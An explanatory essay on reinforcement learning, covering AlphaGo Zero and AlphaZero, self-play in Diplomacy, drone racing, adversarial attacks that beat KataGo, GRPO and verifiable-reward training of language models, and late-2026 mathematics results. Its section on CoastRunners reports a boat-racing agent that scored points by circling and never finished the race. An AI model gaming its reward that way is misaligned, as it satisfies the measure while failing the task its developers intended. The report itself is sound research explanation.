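The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, came within 90 points of a program that had used search to beat a European champion. Training had therefore made the network itself a strong player. But search added another 2,130 points, so most of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best humans depended on looking ahead during the game.

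AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, but it started by learning from human games and also used hand-designed features. Its defeat suggests that the human knowledge gave no lasting advantage, though the match can't show which of these differences mattered.

Silver and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with two networks of the same design. They trained one on human games from an online server and the other by self-play for three days. On a test set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. The human-trained network also played better at the start of training, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of self-play training.

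The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. So although it was worse at guessing the professionals' moves, it was better at judging the positions they reached. The two-move example would lead us to expect this, because a program that learns to play B instead of A becomes a better player but a worse predictor of the experts.

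### Why the learned value network does not set a ceiling

The search relies heavily on the value network's learned evaluations. If the network evaluates a type of position incorrectly, the search will choose the wrong moves, so the network might seem to limit the program as a human teacher's judgement would.

Finished games keep correcting the network. Suppose it gives positions with a certain formation a value of 0.6, but the player wins half of the games from them and loses the other half, so the true value is 0. The overestimate will steer the search towards these positions, and more self-play games will contain them. The targets z from those games will average 0, and training will lower the estimate.

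Underestimates are harder to correct because the program avoids positions that it wrongly considers bad. It reaches these positions mainly through noise and random choices early in the game, but it can also improve its estimates of them by learning from similar positions. Even successful corrections apply to the kinds of positions that occur in self-play, so they can leave weaknesses like those that opponents later found in Go programs.

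The correct values also change as the program improves. A position that is worth 0.4 to a weak player may be worth 0.8 to a stronger one who knows how to finish the game. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its most recent 500,000 games so that the results came from players close to its current strength. The search also gets exact information near the end of a game, when some of its simulations reach a finished board and the rules give the result instead of the network's estimate.

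An early checkers program shows what can happen without this connection to results. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM trained a program to make its evaluation of each position agree with its evaluation of positions a little later in the game. The program received no reward for winning, and its method treated finished games like any other position, so in principle it could have satisfied the training rule by giving every position the same value. Samuel tried to prevent this by fixing a large weight on having more pieces than the opponent. Even so, the program sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and he had to reset part of its evaluation by hand.

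Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, also adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next one. But the value of the last position in each game came from the result. Starting from random parameters, the program played about 300,000 games against itself and matched the best existing programs, including one that Tesauro had trained on expert moves. He later added expert-designed features and a short search, and the program reached roughly the level of the world's best players. After studying its play, leading players changed how they handled some opening positions.

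### From Go to chess and shogi

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Their system, AlphaZero, used the same loss and network design for all three games. Because chess and shogi allow draws, the result z could also be 0. The team dropped the rule that a new network had to win 55% of its test games, and used the latest network to generate the next games.

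AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo, and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Stockfish and Elmo relied on evaluation rules and search methods that people had refined over many years. Computers had passed the best human chess players by 1997.

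In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its network had learned from the results of its own games which moves were promising, and it focused the search on those. AlphaZero rediscovered the common human chess openings and played them often. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

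## What did games and robots provide that made this work, and where did it fail?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned under unusually good conditions. Determining the winner of a game took almost no computation, so the developers could generate millions of games. Because each program played against itself, it won some games even as a beginner, and its opponent improved at the same rate. Drones trained in simulators under similar conditions have beaten human champions in races. But an exact reward has not been enough in every game. A program that learned Diplomacy by playing against itself did badly with other players, and superhuman Go programs lost to opponents that an amateur could beat.

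### Cheap attempts and early wins

A learner needs many attempts because each one provides little information. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first training run, which would take a person more than 500 years of nonstop play at an hour per game.

Some of the attempts also have to succeed. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game. Every move would then have the same return and an advantage of zero, so the beginner could not learn from the results which moves were good. A learner that always beats a weak opponent has the same problem. Self-play avoids both problems because a program and its copy are equally strong. One of them wins even when both play at random, and neither gets far ahead.

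A system may still fail to find the actions that succeed if there are too many to try. In the board game Diplomacy, players give orders to armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which France is doing well unless Austria finds one of two particular combinations. Austria would find one about once in a million tries if it chose at random.

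DORA looks for new combinations of orders similar to those it already rates highly. It takes a promising set of orders, randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the best new set if it would do better against the opponent's current strategy. In a two-player version of the game, this raised the program's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying completely random combinations raised it only to 956.

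### Why an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average

Self-play has a further advantage in two-player *zero-sum* games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player has an *equilibrium* strategy. When both use theirs, neither can improve their average result by being the only one to switch.

If one player keeps to the equilibrium strategy, then by the definition of an equilibrium the opponent can't raise their average result by trying something else. Because the game is zero-sum, the first player's average can't fall. If neither side starts with an advantage, the equilibrium average is zero, so a player who uses the equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average to anyone, including opponents whose style never came up in training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning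 and Planning*, trace this result to John von Neumann's work of 1928 and use it to explain the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against every opponent. If a player instead chooses rock half of the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%, so the player loses an average of 0.25 points per round. But the equilibrium strategy doesn't take full advantage of weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it only breaks even, while always playing paper would win every round.

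Self-play doesn't always find the equilibrium. A learner that trains only against its latest version can move from rock to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock. The mathematical guarantees apply to other methods, many of which average over all the strategies the learner has used. *GARIP* (2026) compared plain self-play with a version that keeps the policy close to a running average of its past versions. It measured each policy's robustness by freezing the policy and training a new opponent to beat it. The running average helped in the five of six games where plain self-play failed to settle. In the sixth, a small relative of shogi on a 3×4 board, plain self-play settled, and the running average made the program weaker.

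### Diplomacy with seven players

The argument fails when a game has more than two players. One player's change of strategy can then hurt a second player and benefit a third, so keeping to an equilibrium strategy no longer protects anyone from losing. Groups of players can also settle into different equilibria. For example, people drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, so an excellent driver who had only practised in Britain would be dangerous in Paris.

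In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players need temporary allies, because an attack often succeeds only if another unit supports exactly that attack. In the "no-press" version they can't talk to each other, so they have to infer from past moves what the others expect.

In the two-player version, DORA beat top human players, scoring 78% on average over 26 games after a correction for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained it on the seven-player game, again without human data, and tested it by putting one program in a game with six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single one would score about 14.3%.

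| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA decisively beat every outsider, so it wasn't simply a weak player. But when two programs were trained in separate runs, each did badly among copies of the other, even though both had learned by the same method from the same exact score, without seeing any human games. Each program had apparently developed its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

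Follow-up work in 2022 used human games to keep the conventions of a program called Diplodocus close to those of people. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human players. They then ran self-play in which each simulated player maximised its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the imitation network. The higher a player's λ, the more it keeps to human habits rather than pursuing the score. Diplodocus learned among simulated players with a range of λ values but used a low one for its own moves. It therefore learned to play well with people without copying all of their mistakes.

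The formula resembles the RLHF objective, but the penalty has a different purpose. Developers use it in RLHF because they distrust the reward, whereas in Diplomacy the score is exact and the penalty addresses uncertainty about how the other six players will behave.

Four programs played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error were too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA leaves little doubt that the human data helped.

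Self-play can work with more than two players if the game offers little room for cooperation. For example, it has produced a superhuman program for six-player poker.

### A drone that beat champions

Millions of attempts are harder to collect in physical sports. A racing drone can fly for only a few minutes at a time, and a beginner would crash it constantly. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) solved this by training their drone, Swift, in a simulator. It practised for 100 million time steps in 50 minutes on one workstation, equivalent to about 12 days of continuous flight at the real drone's rate of 100 commands per second.

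Swift's perception system estimates the drone's position and speed using a camera, motion sensors and a neural network that detects the racing gates. A small control network, with two layers of 128 units, turns this estimate into commands for total thrust and rate of rotation. Only the control network was trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, it was rewarded for progress towards the next gate, for keeping that gate in the camera's view and for smooth commands, and it was penalised for crashing. Each simulated drone started at a randomly chosen gate, so it could practise later parts of the course before mastering the start.

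The real course had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and each race lasted three laps. Three human champions practised on it for a week and then raced Swift head to head. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race, at 17.47 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time.

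Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are weak evidence on their own, since an evenly matched racer would do at least that well about one time in five. The lap times are more convincing, because over hundreds of laps Swift was faster on average than each pilot and varied less. The drones were physically matched, but Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and its sensors measured the drone's motion, which the pilots could not feel. The pilots had the advantage of cameras that refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

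The reward also differed slightly from winning. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing, but Swift kept taking the same risks. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

### Why optimising the task beat following a plan

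Before reinforcement learning, engineers usually divided drone racing into two parts. A planner calculated the fastest route through the gates, and a controller tried to keep the drone on it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two such systems with a policy that learned from a reward for progress towards the next gate. One system followed a planned trajectory with exact timings, and the other followed a planned path but could adjust its timing. All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them with that model, in a more realistic simulation and on a real drone.

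| Method | Simple model | Realistic simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 4.92 s, 44% success | 0% success | 0% success |
| Planned path, flexible timing | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.54 s, 50% success |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.14 s, 100% success | 5.26 s, 100% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

The planned trajectory gave the fastest laps when the model was exactly right, but the real drone crashed immediately after launch. The fastest plan uses the motors' full power all the time, so none is left for corrections. Engineers had previously made this method reliable on a real drone by limiting its thrust, but the lap then took 6.12 seconds.

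Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning won because it had a better objective, rather than because it is a better optimiser. They first used it to train a policy to follow the planned trajectory, and that policy followed the plan less closely than the conventional controller did. They then compared the two objectives using the same learning algorithm. In the realistic simulation, the policy trained to follow the plan failed, while the one trained to make progress passed every gate.

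If a drone drifts off its planned route, a policy rewarded for following that route loses reward until the drone returns, even if another path to the gate is now safer. A policy rewarded for progress can take the safer path. This resembles the difference between imitating experts and learning from the results of games, with the planner as the expert.

In time trials in 2022, a policy of this kind that had trained for ten minutes was faster than the three champions who later raced against Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues' system. The comparison was less fair than Swift's races because external motion-capture cameras gave the policy almost perfect information about its position.

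### How a policy can exploit a simulator

Board games let a policy practise in an exact copy of the conditions it will face. A drone simulator is only an approximation, and training reinforces any manoeuvre that scores well in it, including those that work only because of the simulator's errors. For instance, if the simulated drone has too little air resistance, the policy may learn to rely on speeds that a real drone can't reach.

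AlphaGo Zero's value network also overrated some positions, which led the search to favor them, but the results of finished games corrected these errors. When a simulator is faulty, more practice in it can't correct its errors because the simulator also produces the results. The correction has to come from outside the simulator.

One approach is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator during training. Song and colleagues randomly changed the drone's drag and how strongly its motors responded. A manoeuvre that works for only one value of drag then fails in many attempts, so manoeuvres that work across the whole range get a higher average reward. This helps only if the range includes conditions close to the real ones, and it can make a policy more cautious than necessary.

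Kaufmann and colleagues used real data instead. They flew Swift around the course for about 50 seconds while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They compared these recordings with the drone's own estimates and the simulator's predictions, and built models of the errors in each. They added these models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. But the corrections were specific to that drone and course. A change in lighting could also make the perception system fail, while human pilots adapt to such changes easily.

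### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Racing provides some of the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can exceed human skill in controlling a machine. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to driving and flying at the limit of control, ahead of expert humans and the best planning methods. Besides Swift, it cites a policy that achieved superhuman lap times in Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. That policy's reward was progress along the centre of the track, with a penalty for hitting walls.

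Table tennis is harder to simulate because the ball spins and an opponent chooses where to send it. In May 2025 the technology blogger Alvy described a Google DeepMind robot arm that easily beat novices but could not beat experts (*Un proyecto para construir un robot que juegue al tenis de mesa*).

By August 2026, humanoid robots could sustain a table tennis rally. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes a showcase at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where an AgiBot robot exchanged shots with the former champion. Ten motion-capture cameras around the table tracked the ball for it. The rally reached 20 exchanges, but the leader of one of the competing teams told 新京报 (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026) that Ding was feeding the robot balls to prolong it. He was still surprised by how well the robot stepped across to reach shots far wider than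 those in its training. In another session, two robots rallied for 77 shots.

These robots learned from more than the reward. A team from Tsinghua University rewarded its robot for successful returns, penalised misses, and recorded human players' movements for it to imitate, according to 北京日报's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026). Imitating human players makes this method closer to the first AlphaGo, which started from human games, than to AlphaGo Zero. The team trained the robot in simulation and then refined its play on the real machine.

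### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

An equilibrium strategy for Go would have no weakness for an opponent to exploit, but beating every human doesn't show that a program has found one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo. It was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does.

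The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. A new attacker would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program, so training started against an early version of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the researchers switched its opponent to a stronger version or one that searched more.

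The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker.

The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

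The attacker was a poor player and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

KataGo usually trained against a copy of itself that didn't know how to attack these rings, so its training games probably contained too few of these attacks to correct the error. Its average results against ordinary opponents were superhuman, but it did terribly against an opponent trained to beat it. DORA had the same problem in two-player Diplomacy. It beat top human players, but a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

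### Attempts to repair the blind spot

KataGo's developers began running a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with these rings. This stopped the original attacker. After Wang's team trained it further against a defended version of KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had more than twice as much training on such positions. A new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker used a different trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, but was less effective against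 longer searches.

The team also spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. It also used a ring. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the different versions of the attack about equally easy to counter, whereas the program apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea.

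The design of the network doesn't seem to be the cause. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs that ring attacks have beaten. All five used convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small patches. The researchers therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat that too. *ResTNet* (2024) mixed the two designs and greatly reduced the attack's average success rate from 70%. However, that test used an existing attacker, and KataGo had also learned to stop existing attackers before new ones beat it.

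The defences made attacks take more compute to find, and attackers generally win less often when KataGo searches for longer. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might eventually make successful attacks impractical to find.

### A score that wasn't the race

KataGo's reward was correct, but the program failed to maximise it against some opponents. A program can also do very well on a fixed reward that doesn't match the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, assuming a high score would mean a good race.

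The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. Yet its score, the measure it was trained on, was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

The reward for progress in drone racing was also a substitute for winning, but it had no such loophole. A drone earns one point for each metre it flies towards the next gate and loses one for each metre it flies away. Flying in circles therefore gains almost nothing, and once the drone passes a gate, the following gate becomes the target. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared and the boat lost nothing by going back. DeepMind (2020) explains this failure by noting that extra rewards along the way can change which strategy is best, unless they follow a mathematical form in which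 returning to an earlier state cancels whatever the agent gained by leaving it.

The points in CoastRunners took little compute to calculate and had no random error, and the program had plenty of attempts. Further training on the same score could only have made it better at circling. Anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

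## Do language models trained on checkable answers improve in the same way?

In mathematics, a program can compare a language model's final answer with the known one, or check a whole proof. This makes the reward closer to the result of a Go game than to the points in CoastRunners, which were a poor stand-in for the race. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes successful attempts more likely, much as reinforcement learning did with moves A and B. But the model starts from human text, and it has no opponent that improves along with it.

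By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Researchers still disagree about how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining.

### One update of GRPO

A popular algorithm for RLVR is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another.

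Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem, sampling at random so that they differ. Each contains reasoning followed by a final answer in a marked box. In the set-up that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight are correct.

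GRPO estimates the advantage of each answer from the average and spread of the group's rewards, as *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero.

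The group mean is an estimate of the policy's average return, which was known in the two-move example. An older algorithm, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), usually trains a second network to estimate that average. GRPO doesn't use this network, but it has to generate several answers to every problem.

Every token in an answer receives the answer's advantage. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely. A limit taken from PPO keeps the change small. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 in that round does not improve the training objective. Developers can also add a KL penalty. The policy then generates answers to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

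This feedback is crude because a wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one slip, and the update makes all ten less likely. Training can still reinforce useful habits, because they occur more often in correct answers. Suppose half of the model's answers include a check of the arithmetic. Answers with a check are right 40% of the time and the rest are right 10% of the time, so the overall rate is again 25%. Answers with a check have an average advantage of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +0.35, and the others have −0.35. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

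### Problems that are too hard or too easy

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

| Chance that a single answer is correct | Chance that a group of eight has both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% |

A problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

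Generating more answers helps, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, show that the difficulty goes deeper than unlucky sampling. They prove that the expected gradient for a prompt, which is what the policy would follow with unlimited samples, has a size of at most

6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When nearly all of a model's answers get the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if that reward is very low.

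Razin and colleagues then looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts with low rewards that hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little for them. Larger learning rates and higher temperatures were not enough to fix this. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked better, because it taught the model to produce some good answers. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach about 95% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

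Go programs mostly avoid this trouble because self-play gives them a stronger opponent as they improve, but a set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves. Developers have to keep finding problems that the model solves only some of the time. A model that starts with no successes needs help from another source, and pretraining on human text provides much of it. An untrained network producing random tokens would almost never write a correct solution to a competition problem.

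### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early demonstration for language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning, so this training included no demonstrations of how to reason. The model received rewards for correct final answers in mathematics, for programs that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

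At each of 10,400 training steps, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems. That makes about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run.

The researchers followed its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. When the model answered each problem many times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try a second approach when the first failed.

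*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes these habits as arising spontaneously from reinforcement learning. But the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of human reasoning, including people correcting themselves. DeepSeek also acknowledged that some web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The "zero" in R1-Zero therefore means no supervised examples after pretraining, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all.

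R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released for general use, on examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning and added a large round of supervised fine-tuning afterwards. R1's abilities therefore come partly from supervised training.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a *tactic*, a command that transforms or proves part of it. A network with about 3 billion parameters generates tactics and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search explores the most promising tactics.

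Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe AlphaProof's training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of Lean proofs written by people. To get enough practice problems, the team used a language model to translate roughly a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Each problem could yield several versions, for a total of about 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the proofs it found.

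Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did less damage than a wrong reference answer would. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and any proof of it is valid, so the model doesn't learn false mathematics even if the problem differs from the original.

AlphaProof also trained while it was trying to solve very hard problems. It generated many variants of the target problem, including simpler ones, and practised on those. This helps when every attempt at the target fails, because some variants are easy enough to produce a first success.

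AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed up to three days of computing for a single problem, while contestants have nine hours over two days for all six.

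### The mathematics results of late 2026

Two years later, in October 2026, OpenAI published a model's proof of an open research problem, the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers all dimensions and depends on a new auxiliary differential equation. It also settles two other well-known conjectures that follow from local smoothing. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

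On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked since the 1930s whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Anthropic's model Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

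Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history of the proof. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier question. Claude's construction and OpenAI's both build the operator from blocks, but OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart, whereas Claude's couples copies of the same block through small perturbations. An internal research model had the proof by 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

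Reinforcement learning isn't necessarily what produced these results, even though a policy that merely reproduced the average mathematician would not have found them. OpenAI has published much more about how it used its models than about how it trained them. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about a proof from September that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and was still training it at the time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, with the ability to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. When a smaller group solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff also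 used another AI tool to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean.

The account doesn't mention what rewards the model received in training. Nor does OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large set of results in October. OpenAI released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the number of problems attempted, and estimates of the computing used. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Anthropic didn't disclose exactly which model found the proof for the invariant subspace problem.

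Reinforcement learning probably contributed, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as central to reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. But pretraining, tools, teams of agents, earlier papers and human direction contributed too, and no one can separate their effects using the companies' accounts. Controlled experiments on smaller models are more useful for this.

### Does RLVR add ability or make it reliable?

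These experiments rely on a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. At a solve rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had mostly made the models better at producing solutions that the base models could already produce.

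Training can improve a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for both problems. While it fails every attempt at the second problem, no reward reinforces the rare approach that would have solved it, so updates from the first problem can make that approach even rarer.

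A model that gets many attempts can reach some correct answers by guessing. On the AIME, a program that picked a random number from 0 to 999 would be right 0.1% of the time, which gives it a pass@256 of 23%. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check for this, and found that the base model had written at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 hard but solvable school-level problems. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely to pass the tests. Wen, Liu and colleagues reached a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an answer only if another model also judged its reasoning to be correct, and on AIME problems the trained model then stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. So when contests are graded only on the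 final answer, luck may explain part of why base models catch up after many attempts, but it doesn't explain all of it.

The loss at high k may also come more from the objective than from reinforcement learning itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning maximises only pass@1. It proposes MaxRL, whose objective approximates the logarithm of the success rate. The logarithm gives much more weight to problems the model rarely solves, since an increase from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

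The change takes one line of code. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and MaxRL gives it +7. If seven in eight are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 from GRPO and +0.14 from MaxRL. In the paper's experiments, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on every model and task. On mathematics problems, with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently. MaxRL still learns nothing from a group with no correct answer.

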